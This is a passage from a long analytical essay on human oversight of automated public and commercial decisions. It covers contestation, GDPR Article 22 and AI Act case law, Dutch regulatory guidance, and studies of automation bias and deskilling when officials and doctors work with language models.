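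Feeling disrespected doesn't prove that a claimant has been wronged. Suppose a computer program refuses her benefit because her income is above the legal limit, explains the calculation, and would correct any error as soon as she sent a valid payslip. She may still find it insulting to deal with a machine. But because the decision was right and she could have corrected a wrong one, her complaint has to rest on one of the more contested philosophical accounts of dignity.

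An office can also wrong people who are content. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. For example, the benefits office could employ someone to glance at each suspension and sign it. Clara might think the procedure fairer than before, but she would still lose her income, and the official would still know nothing about the man outside the building. If her feelings determined whether she was wronged, the office could remove the wrong by publicizing the signature.

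Average ratings also hide disagreement. Black liberal participants were less reassured by a reviewing judge than other participants were. The experiments don't show why, but people who expect a judge to be biased have good reason not to be reassured by one. A government that went by the majority's feelings would overlook this disagreement.

How people feel about a procedure still matters. A procedure that humiliates people harms them even if it gives them what they are due, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite research suggesting that people obey the law partly because they consider it fair. Complaints can also contain claims that an office can check. The participant who thought that a borrower might have become terminally ill had raised a possibility that the lender could have asked about. An office would learn more from following up that remark than from an average fairness score.

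### Contesting a decision, step by step

Contestation means challenging a decision, with reasons, before someone who can change it. It could have given Clara some influence, whether or not she felt respected. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws on administrative law for ideas on how to arrange it.

A claimant first needs notice that the office has made a decision or is about to make one. Michigan's emails failed to give clear notice, since even someone who opened one could have missed that it concerned suspected fraud. The claimant also needs to know how long she has to reply and what happens if she doesn't.

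Next, Clara needs reasons that show her what to dispute. Participants in the British study liked explanations that told the applicant what to change, and one said of a statistic about women's bank accounts that it "gives you nothing". But such advice doesn't always help someone challenge a decision. If the office told Clara that it would have kept paying her if she had missed only two appointments, she would know how to avoid another suspension. To contest this one, she needs to know that the rules excuse absences for a good reason and that the office has recorded no such reason for hers.

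She can then give her own account. Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, points out that it is often unclear whether people may contest the data, the use of an algorithm at all, or the result of an algorithm that worked as intended. Clara's data are accurate, since she did miss three appointments, and the program worked as its designers intended. An office that accepts only corrections to its data would therefore turn her away. She has to be able to argue that she had a good reason for missing them, and to support this with evidence that a person in her position could realistically obtain.

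Someone with the power to change the result must then consider what Clara has said. A reviewer who reruns the program will get the same answer, and one who can't contact her may be unable to resolve a doubt about her story. The timing of the review also matters. Pursuit reports that guidance on Europe's data protection law, which gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, suggests an internal review after the decision. Unless the office delays the suspension, Clara may have to live without an income until the reviewer replies.

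Finally, the reviewer makes a new decision and explains it. If Clara wins, the office has to pay what it owes her and correct her record, or the program may suspend her again the next month. It should also tell whoever maintains the program why she won, so that the same mistake doesn't keep affecting other people, as happened under Robodebt.

### Who gets through

People can drop out at every step. Suppose the imaginary benefits office wrongly refuses 60 people, and 80 percent of those who reach each of the five steps get through it. The office then corrects 60 × 0.8⁵, or about 20, of the refusals.

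As Reuben Binns warned, the people with the fewest resources are the least likely to object, and small disadvantages at each step add up to a large one. Suppose 30 better-off and 30 worse-off claimants must complete five steps to get a refusal corrected. If 90 percent of the better-off claimants who reach each step complete it, and 70 percent of the worse-off ones do, about 18 of the better-off get their refusal corrected (30 × 0.9⁵), but only about 5 of the others (30 × 0.7⁵).

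The real losses can be much larger, judging by Michigan's figures. Only about 7 percent of the fraud findings the state re-examined had gone through appeals, but the agency later reversed most of the others.

The people who contest decisions also determine what an office learns. If it adds a new absence code only after a successful challenge, its list will reflect the problems of people who are good at challenging decisions. The office could take some of the burden off claimants by contacting each one before a refusal takes effect, as the European Commission suggested for lenders in 1992, though some claimants still wouldn't answer.

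Binns's other objection was that nobody contests a wrongly favourable decision, so the office's 40 wrong payments would stand. Wrong payments can hurt the recipients too, if the office discovers the mistake years later and demands back money they spent in good faith. If the office adjusted its program only in response to complaints, it would keep making the program more lenient, because it would hear about wrong refusals but not wrong payments. To find the wrong payments, the office has to check a random sample of the claims it approved.

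## How the law defined meaningful human involvement, 2016–2026

A claimant can contest a decision effectively only if someone has a duty to listen to her. In the European Union, the main such rule for automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 to replace the 1995 directive. Regulators and courts have since tried to define how much a person must do before a decision stops counting as automated. Their tests differ in what they can reveal. For example, an inspector might confirm that an official read a file without learning whether the official improved the decision or listened to the claimant.

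### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The 1995 directive had let each country choose between a ban and a right that applied only if people exercised it. Lazcoz and de Hert report that European regulators, most scholars and two Dutch district courts read Article 22 as a ban, which an institution has to follow even if nobody objects.

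The ban has three exceptions. An institution may decide by machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the institution must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In 2021 the Italian regulator fined the food delivery company Foodinho 2.6 million euros, partly because it had not provided these safeguards for its riders.

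For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires "suitable measures" without listing any. This gap affects benefit claimants because public bodies can't usually rely on contract or consent. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, made this point in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter to the country's tax authority. Dutch law generally permits public bodies to automate decisions, but the regulator concluded that this permission lacks the safeguards the GDPR requires. Officials therefore have to check, for each automated process, whether ordinary administrative law protects people well enough. The GDPR doesn't guarantee human intervention for Clara, whose benefit the program suspended because of appointments she had good reason to miss, though national law might.

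Under Article 22, then, an official who reviews a decision before it takes effect keeps it outside the ban, while an official who reviews it on request helps the person contest it. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the rights to be heard and to contest apply only to the second kind of review. If an office has someone review every suspension in advance, Article 22 does not entitle claimants to put their case to that reviewer. They also lose the specific right to information about the program's logic, as could happen under the 1995 directive, and the office does not have to tell them that a reviewer was involved.

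The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, addressed lost influence more directly in its updated data protection convention. The convention gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Under this wording, an inspector would have to find out whether anyone considered what Clara said.

### Authority, competence and real consideration

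The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, published guidelines on Article 22 in 2017 and revised them in 2018. It warned that an institution "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require meaningful oversight by a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If the person concerned requests a review, the reviewer must also consider any additional information that person provides.

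This standard rules out an official who signs whatever the program produces, but meeting it doesn't show whether a more diligent official improves decisions. The benefits official who introduced more errors than she corrected could satisfy every part of it, and so could most of the bail judges who made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it.

The duty to consider all relevant data is also harder to meet than it looks. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the legal scholar Maja Brkan, who observed that a program may base its result on complex relations in data about many other people. A reviewer who has only one claimant's file can't easily explain why the result should be different unless she knows a fact that the program lacked. This is one more reason to let her speak to the claimant.

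Whether the standard addresses lost influence depends largely on whether "relevant data" includes unrecorded facts. If it does, an official who suspends Clara without asking why she missed her appointments has not considered all the relevant data. If it covers only the existing file, the official can meet the standard and still leave Clara with no more influence than she had with the program.

### Uber and Ola drivers

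Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested the standard in the Amsterdam District Court. In three 2021 judgments, the court followed the Working Party and held that a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human intervention.

In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. Uber said its software flagged suspicious behaviour, but employees in a risk team investigated before anyone closed an account. The District Court accepted that people had made these decisions, but in Ola's case it found that software had deducted money from drivers' earnings without a person taking part.

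Amsterdam's Court of Appeal disagreed about Uber in April 2023, holding that for several of the drivers, the human contribution to the decision to close their accounts was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications its employees had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

The two courts used much the same definition but reached opposite results, largely because the appeal judges wanted proof of what the employees had done. The burden of proof matters because a driver cannot find out what happened inside a risk team. An organisation that has to produce evidence also has a reason to keep records and give its reviewers enough time.

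Neither court had to decide whether the drivers were guilty of fraud. The appeal judges considered whether anyone had spoken to the drivers, which bears more on the drivers' loss of influence over the decision than on its accuracy. A company could satisfy the judges by interviewing every driver and still make as many false accusations as before.

### When a score counts as the decision

An institution can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply if a program only produces a score and somebody else makes the decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted this argument in 2014 under the old directive, in a case about the credit scoring company SCHUFA. The EU's Court of Justice rejected it under the GDPR in December 2023, in another SCHUFA case.

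A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it answered only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated scores and SCHUFA didn't decide on loans.

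The judgment makes it harder for two companies to avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between them. It also gives people some influence over their score, if the scoring company has someone who can consider their objections. A borrower may still need to persuade the lender, because a corrected score doesn't oblige it to make the loan.

Like an override rate, the "draws strongly" test doesn't show whether a reviewer makes good decisions. Two of the offices compared earlier had identical programs, and the official in each overrode 2 percent of the results. One corrected all 20 of the program's mistakes, while the other changed 20 correct results to wrong ones. Both offices drew strongly on the program, so a court applying the test would presumably treat them alike. That is reasonable if the purpose is to give people rights against the company that produced the score.

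In February 2025 the Court of Justice added that people must receive a usable explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person was entitled to learn, in understandable terms, which data the assessor had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* reports that the Dutch regulator sees such explanations as a way for people to check the data and exercise their rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision. An explanation is poor by that standard if Clara cannot tell from it that her reasons would matter.

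### Decisions made in several stages

Many institutions use a program at one stage and people at another, which makes it hard to say where the decision happens. Reuben Binns and the legal scholar Michael Veale examined this problem in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021).

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications. Software rejects 900 of them, and a manager carefully interviews the remaining 100 applicants and hires five. The software alone decided the outcome for the 900 rejected applicants, though someone who looked only at the final stage would find a thorough human decision. Binns and Veale point out that an institution can automate decisions for some people in this way even though its process as a whole involves a lot of human work.

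Binns and Veale also asked whether an effect is significant if it could have been serious but wasn't. When a program selects a taxpayer for an audit, an inspector may clear her or may impose a large bill. The selection might count as significant for everyone it could harm, or only for the people it did harm. On the second reading, a tax office wouldn't know whether it had needed safeguards until it was too late to provide them. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases like these.

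In 2020 a court in The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch government system that searched data for signs of benefit and tax fraud. The court didn't decide whether Article 22 applied, but it held that submitting a risk report about someone and keeping it in a register significantly affected that person's private life.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a special law if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and if a meaningful human assessment comes before any significant consequence. In a 2025 letter, it explained to the tax authority how to apply this. A light, routine check normally doesn't affect a taxpayer significantly, nor does the greater chance that her mistakes will be found. That changes if the tax authority keeps a record of her as a risk, shares it with other public bodies, or selects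 her again every year. The regulator gives the example of chronically ill people on low incomes whose large deductions for medical costs might lead to repeated checks.

This approach has the advantage of considering effects over several years, since any single check may do a person little harm. It also makes clear that a selection stays within Article 22 if an official looks at the case only after the consequences have begun.

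### The Dutch regulator's tests

The Dutch Data Protection Authority also tried to explain what reviewers should do. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), suggests that institutions consider the reviewer's judgment, the design of the program, the working process and how the organisation is run. The regulator published the final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), reviewers must consider all relevant factors beyond the program's inputs.

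In one example from the draft, which is close to Clara's case, a program might draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is secret for her protection. A reviewer can catch the mistake if she is allowed to contact the person and take the answer into account. But the regulator warns that asking for more information can burden people, so offices should train reviewers to know when it is worthwhile.

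The draft also shows how an employer can undermine a reviewer's formal authority. Employment offices in Poland allowed staff to correct the profiles that a program assigned to unemployed people, but the staff handbook said the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff that the ministry would check their corrections and make them explain themselves. Staff rarely departed from the program's profiles. Examining only their legal powers would not have revealed this pressure.

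The regulator suggests tracking how often reviewers reject results as a starting point for investigating whether review works. Institutions can also count complaints, have reviewers decide some cases without the program, or plant wrong results among the real ones to see whether reviewers catch them.

Planted mistakes can reveal over-reliance if the file contains evidence of them. But they measure only how often reviewers reject wrong results. Officials who rejected every result would catch every planted mistake, but the imaginary benefits office would then decide only 100 of its 1,000 real claims correctly. The office therefore also has to check how often reviewers accept correct results.

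None of these tests shows whether claimants have regained any influence. To find out, an inspector could look for cases in which a relevant reply changed the result, and ask what happened to people who sent one. Few complaints might mean that the office treats claimants well, or that claimants have given up.

The Dutch tax authority's records suggest that few institutions were ready for such testing. In 2025 it was using more than 100 tools to select taxpayers or tax returns for attention, and the oldest dated from the mid-1990s. It said people intervened in more than three-quarters of them, and the regulator told it to find out whether that intervention was meaningful. Staff had carried out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of risks and safeguards, for fewer than a tenth of the tools. They had based the selection criteria for 40 percent of the tools on general experience,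 which the regulator did not accept as an adequate justification. The regulator asked for a plan to fix these problems by 1 December 2025.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. Its high-risk category includes many systems that influence decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, interpret its results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Another provision requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

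Article 14 also explicitly mentions automation bias, and requires developers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The European Commission described the same danger in 1992. Skitka's experiment with specially trained students showed that awareness is a weak remedy.

The stated aim of human oversight in Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This aim concerns decision quality more than lost influence over decisions, although a wrong or unfair decision can violate someone's rights too. Lazcoz and de Hert, writing about the Commission's 2021 draft, welcomed its attention to design but doubted that human intervention could make up for a flawed machine.

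Developers have to meet the design requirements before they put a system on the market. An assessor can check at that point whether the system has an override button and a clear display, but not how a particular benefits office will use it, how many files each official will have to review in a day, or whether managers will punish overrides. A well-designed system can therefore still harm both decision quality and autonomy.

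The high-risk duties don't yet apply. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

The EDPS proposed a more demanding standard in September 2025, in a paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation. Under this standard, human oversight is meaningful if it actively improves the quality of the system's decisions. Even a diligent official would fail if the system would have done better alone. This is the only test described here that compares decisions made with and without human oversight.

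The EDPS also recommends a presumption of automation. If reviewers rely heavily on a program's recommendations, the organisation should treat the program as if it were deciding by itself, and add effective safeguards. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. They may have been right to follow it, so the presumption is more useful as a precaution than as evidence of bad decisions.

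The weakness of the EDPS definition is that an official can improve accuracy without hearing from anyone. If the benefits office gave its reviewer access to employers' records, she might correct many wrong refusals without giving Clara a chance to explain her absences.

### Changes in Britain, platform work and California

Some lawmakers are relaxing the ban on automated decisions, and others are requiring human decisions for particular kinds of work. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to fully automate most decisions that have significant effects on people, with tighter limits where the decisions involve sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the people affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human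 involvement, and anyone applying that definition must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

The British approach relies on people to ask for review. This may give someone like Clara more influence than she would have with a reviewer who never hears from her, since she can explain why the result is wrong. But it still has the usual limits of review on request.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22. The new wording would state when institutions may make solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. At present, a lender may find it hard to argue that automation is necessary when its staff could assess the application.

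Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app, such as a driver or courier. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply to a request for review within two weeks. Reviewers need the authority to override the software, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate how decisions made or supported by its systems affect workers.

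This addresses more of the problem than Article 22. The protection for reviewers deals with the fear that kept Polish employment staff from correcting profiles, and the right to a reasoned reply gives workers some influence. The periodic evaluation could also uncover patterns of bad decisions, but only if platforms compare their reviewers' decisions with good evidence of which decisions were right.

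California banned AI-only firing decisions in September 2026. The ban's value will depend on how much a manager must do before a dismissal no longer counts as automated, a question European courts have also struggled with.

The table compares what someone enforcing the main standards could learn from applying them.

| Standard | What an inspector would examine | Could it reveal better decisions? | Could it reveal restored influence? |
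|---|---|---|---|
| Working Party, review in advance | The reviewer's authority, competence and use of relevant data | No | Only if relevant data include the person's own account |
| Working Party, review on request | The same, plus any information from the person | No | Partly |
| Court of Justice, SCHUFA | How strongly others rely on a score | No | No, but it gives people rights they can use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the system's design allows effective oversight | No | No |
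| EDPS definition | Whether the reviewer improves the system's decisions | Yes | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Human decisions, replies to workers and periodic evaluations | Possibly, through the evaluations | Yes, if replies show that reviewers considered workers' reasons |

### Accountability or a failed right

Lazcoz and de Hert argue that Article 22 works poorly as an individual right and should mainly make organisations accountable. Under the GDPR, an institution must be able to show that it processes data lawfully, fairly and accurately. If it uses human reviewers for this purpose, it should have to show that they contribute.

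Lazcoz and de Hert argue mainly that nobody can tell from a single decision whether a reviewer has automation bias. An official who accepts a wrong refusal may have ignored a payslip, or the file may not have contained one. Over several hundred decisions, however, an institution can see whether she catches the mistakes that the files reveal. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore reject Noto La Diega's view that the meaningfulness of an intervention can be judged only case by case. They want institutions to assess it before a system is used and during its use, as part of the data protection impact assessment.

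They also say that an institution that finds its reviewers add nothing should try another way of combining people and software. If no arrangement works, it should treat its decisions as solely automated, which makes them unlawful unless an exception applies. This would give institutions a reason to measure their reviewers' performance honestly only if a regulator was likely to check. Otherwise, the threat of having to stop using a system would give them a reason not to measure it. The Dutch tax authority had done so few assessments that its regulator couldn't have relied on them.

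Adams-Prassl is harsher, concluding that the right to a human decision "has failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity. He would replace the general right with human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" and better ways to contest automated decisions.

The evidence on accuracy supports him against any general claim that human review improves decisions, but it doesn't show that human review always fails. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County noticed many faulty scores, and one bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm. The problem with Article 22 is that it doesn't distinguish these reviewers from much worse ones.

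His claim about dignity is harder to assess, because people disagree about what dignity requires. If it requires a chance to affect the result, the basic ban in Article 22 has indeed not secured it, since an official can satisfy the usual test without hearing from the claimant. The right to contest comes closer, but it applies only to some automated decisions, and often only after they have taken effect. If dignity requires that a human make the decision, Article 22 does secure it whenever it forces an institution to give a person a decision that would otherwise have been automated. Figures about reviewers' mistakes won't persuade someone who values human decisions for their own sake that the right has failed.

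Lazcoz and de Hert agree with Adams-Prassl that human intervention will fail without proper organisation to support it, and Adams-Prassl still wants humans involved. They differ mainly over whether the law should keep requiring a human decision as a starting point. Keeping the requirement gives regulators something to enforce while institutions gather evidence, but it also lets an institution claim human involvement when its reviewer contributes nothing.

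Organisational assessment could also come too late for Clara. An office that followed Lazcoz and de Hert's advice might discover at its yearly assessment that its official had never reversed a suspension, and by then Clara could have lost her home.

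## Language models, loss of skill and the decision-maker's own autonomy, 2023–2026

The programs that regulators and courts have examined mostly produce a score, a flag or a category. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can also write reasons for a decision. An office can use ChatGPT or a similar system to summarise a claimant's file, recommend a decision and draft a letter explaining it.

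This could help Clara, whose reason for missing her appointments had no code in the database. A language model can process a letter about a violent former partner, so what she writes could affect the recommendation. It also changes the official's job. The official used to receive a number and had to open the file to learn anything about the case, but now she receives an argument written by the system she is supposed to check.

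### Checking an argument instead of a score

Suppose the model recommends suspending Clara's benefit because she missed three appointments, received a reminder before each one and has sent no medical evidence. These three statements are true, but the model has left out the sentence in her letter about the man waiting outside the building. An official who checks each statement against the file will find no errors. The office bought the model so that officials wouldn't have to read the letters, but the official will notice the omission only if she reads Clara's letter herself.

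The same model may then draft the reply to Clara. A letter that mentions her circumstances will look like proof that someone considered them, even if the official only skimmed the draft. The reasons it gives may also have had little to do with the recommendation, so Clara could spend her appeal disputing a reason that made no difference. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a language model's explanations can misrepresent how it reached its answer.

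*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident, fluent text also makes automation bias worse, but identifies no study that tested this directly. Serious over-reliance can occur without such text. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw only a suggested category for each breast X-ray. When the category was wrong, the share of X-rays rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers.

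### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of how doctors respond when ChatGPT is wrong. *Trust or Verify?* sets out the plan for the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan took part, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

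Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given altered ones averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered cases was about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 percent of participants in each group chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

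The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show that wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice. One group received three good hints that the other didn't, which may explain part of the gap. A simulation with 223 health professionals did include a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises the simulation as finding that wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely.

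Qazi and colleagues also made half of the advice given to one group wrong, so their averages are a poor guide to how doctors would do with ChatGPT's usual mix of right and wrong answers. That mix can be very helpful. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one.

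*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured both benefit and over-reliance in one experiment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

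The researchers also generated the assistant's suggestions for the other consultations but didn't show them to the doctors. When the main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who didn't see it. Anyone who counted only agreement with wrong suggestions would therefore blame the assistant for many mistakes that the doctors would have made alone. The 17-point difference is large enough to worry about, but it wasn't statistically significant.

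### Stronger models and rarer mistakes

GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and newer models generally make fewer mistakes. That helps patients and claimants directly, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, because reviewers see them less often and they probably occur more in cases that people also find difficult. Researchers who plant errors in a trial can put a wrong diagnosis into an easy case, so doctors may catch a larger share of planted errors than of a strong model's own mistakes.

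None of these trials compared a weaker model with a stronger one, so it's unclear how much less useful reviewers will become as models improve. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists, even the older GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of doctors, including those who could see its advice. This fits the earlier meta-analysis, in which adding a person lowered accuracy when the AI system was better than the person.

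### Working without the machine again

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators' skills would fade with disuse. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a similar effect at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

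In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 colonoscopies performed without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they hadn't randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so another change at the clinics could have caused it. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, though advanced ones were too rare for this to be certain.

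Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to waiting for a mark on the screen. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop, which they saw in several centres and most of the doctors, "points to a genuine change in behavior". If attention is the problem, it might return sooner than a lost skill would.

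*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a longer study, found no such decline. It followed one centre for three years and compared 4,712 matched patients, half of whom had examinations with AI. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the software arrived got better at finding them without it, and weaker doctors stayed about the same. This study also didn't assign doctors at random, and one centre may be unusual. Based on the two studies, loss of skill is a serious possibility but not an established effect.

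The Polish result, even if right, doesn't show that clinics should avoid the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic's detection rate rose by 8.1 points in examinations with AI and fell by 6 points in those without it, the clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than about 43 percent of examinations. But if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

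Other evidence is self-reported. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes interviews or surveys, including one in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do tasks unaided. However, people can lose confidence without losing skill, or lose skill without noticing. The paper also cites an experiment that measured performance, in which students who had used AI prompts to review each other's work wrote shorter and more generic feedback once the prompts were removed. This shows that the students depended on the prompts but doesn't establish that they had lost an ability they once had.

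### Handing over a task and losing one's values

An official who relies on a language model may decide more claims correctly but still lose some autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues focus on "domain-specific autonomy", a person's ability to govern her own actions within an area of skill, such as assessing claims. This requires the competence to make informed judgments in that area and values that are her own.

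Competence includes knowing when to trust a tool. Anyone can see that a shovel is broken, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing will spoil a scan. Most AI systems give no comparable sign that they are failing, so users can judge whether to trust them only by their general accuracy. Users may feel that their work is going smoothly while their decisions are getting worse.

Buijsman and colleagues accept some loss of competence. A programmer who lets an AI system write code may get worse at writing it alone, but this can be harmless if the two produce better software together. Calculators have similarly weakened people's mental arithmetic without causing many problems. But calculators are far more reliable than AI systems, and their serious failures are easier to spot, so an official who can no longer assess a claim without AI is in a worse position than an accountant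 who can't do long division.

They consider it much worse for people to lose control over their values. In their view, a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she can at least become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits the person she wants to be. Suppose an official believes in giving claimants the benefit of the doubt. For a year, she edits drafts that describe missing documents as a failure to cooperate, and she gradually starts to see claimants as uncooperative. She then feels no conflict when she signs the drafts, because she agrees with them.

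Buijsman and colleagues cite two experiments that make such a change plausible. In one, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a language model that the researchers had biased for or against it. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned in the direction of the model's bias. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30 percent when it didn't. In the other experiment, people classified medical images with a biased AI system and kept making the same kind of mistake as the system after the researchers removed it.

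Both experiments measured effects soon after people used the system. Buijsman and colleagues infer that such shifts persist and build up, but nobody has shown this for officials over months or years.

It is also hard to explain why a language model's unnoticed influence would undermine an official's autonomy. Officials absorb attitudes from colleagues and managers without noticing, and we don't usually say that this destroys their autonomy. A language model may differ because every official in a country could be using the same one, whereas colleagues disagree with one another. Such widespread use is a good reason to worry about uniform decisions, but it doesn't show that an individual official's values are less her own.

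Claimants also may not benefit when officials follow their own values. An official who despises claimants might treat them better after a year of working from a model's polite drafts. An official's independence protects claimants mainly when the rules or the program are bad, as when Michigan's staff hesitated to accuse people of fraud. The state openly removed that hesitation by automating the decisions, whereas a model might gradually weaken it without anyone deciding that it should.

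### Seeing the evidence and deferring anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues are more concerned with officials who see that the machine may be wrong and follow it anyway. They call this strong automation bias. They consider the weak form, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence, closer to negligence. The strong form involves epistemic deference, which means treating someone else's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

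They accept that deference is sometimes sensible. In the imaginary benefits office, an official working alone would disagree with the program about 170 of the 1,000 claims. She would be right about 60 of them and the program about 110. If she knew only that she and the program disagreed, she should follow the program. But if she has a payslip that contradicts it, the program's record on other claims is a poor reason to ignore the payslip.

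Jovchevski and colleagues argue on several grounds that this kind of deference damages autonomy. Suppose a radiologist firmly believes that a growth looks dangerous, but sends the patient home because the software has labelled it benign. She is acting against her own belief. This argument doesn't cover people who are unsure of their judgment and have reason to trust the software more. But even they may fail to govern themselves if they see the software make repeated mistakes and still trust it just as much. Continuing to trust it after a single mistake wouldn't show such a failure, because good systems also make mistakes.

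Their broadest argument is that officials who have to justify each departure from the program's output, but never their agreement with it, may stop seeing themselves as people with the authority to decide. The employer would then be partly responsible for the officials' loss of autonomy.

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that a mistake a person makes by deferring to an automated system is morally more troubling than the same mistake by a fully automated system. On their account, an office keeps a human involved in serious decisions so that someone can justify each one with reasons about the case, and "the system is usually right" is not a reason about the case. Their claim is more convincing as a complaint about dishonesty, because the office has told the claimant that a person considered her case. It is hard to accept as a claim about harm, because she loses the same income either way.

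People also defer to automated tools to protect themselves, as some bail judges may have done. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk scores were reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Redesigning the tool would do little to change this kind of deference.

### Explanations that people can check

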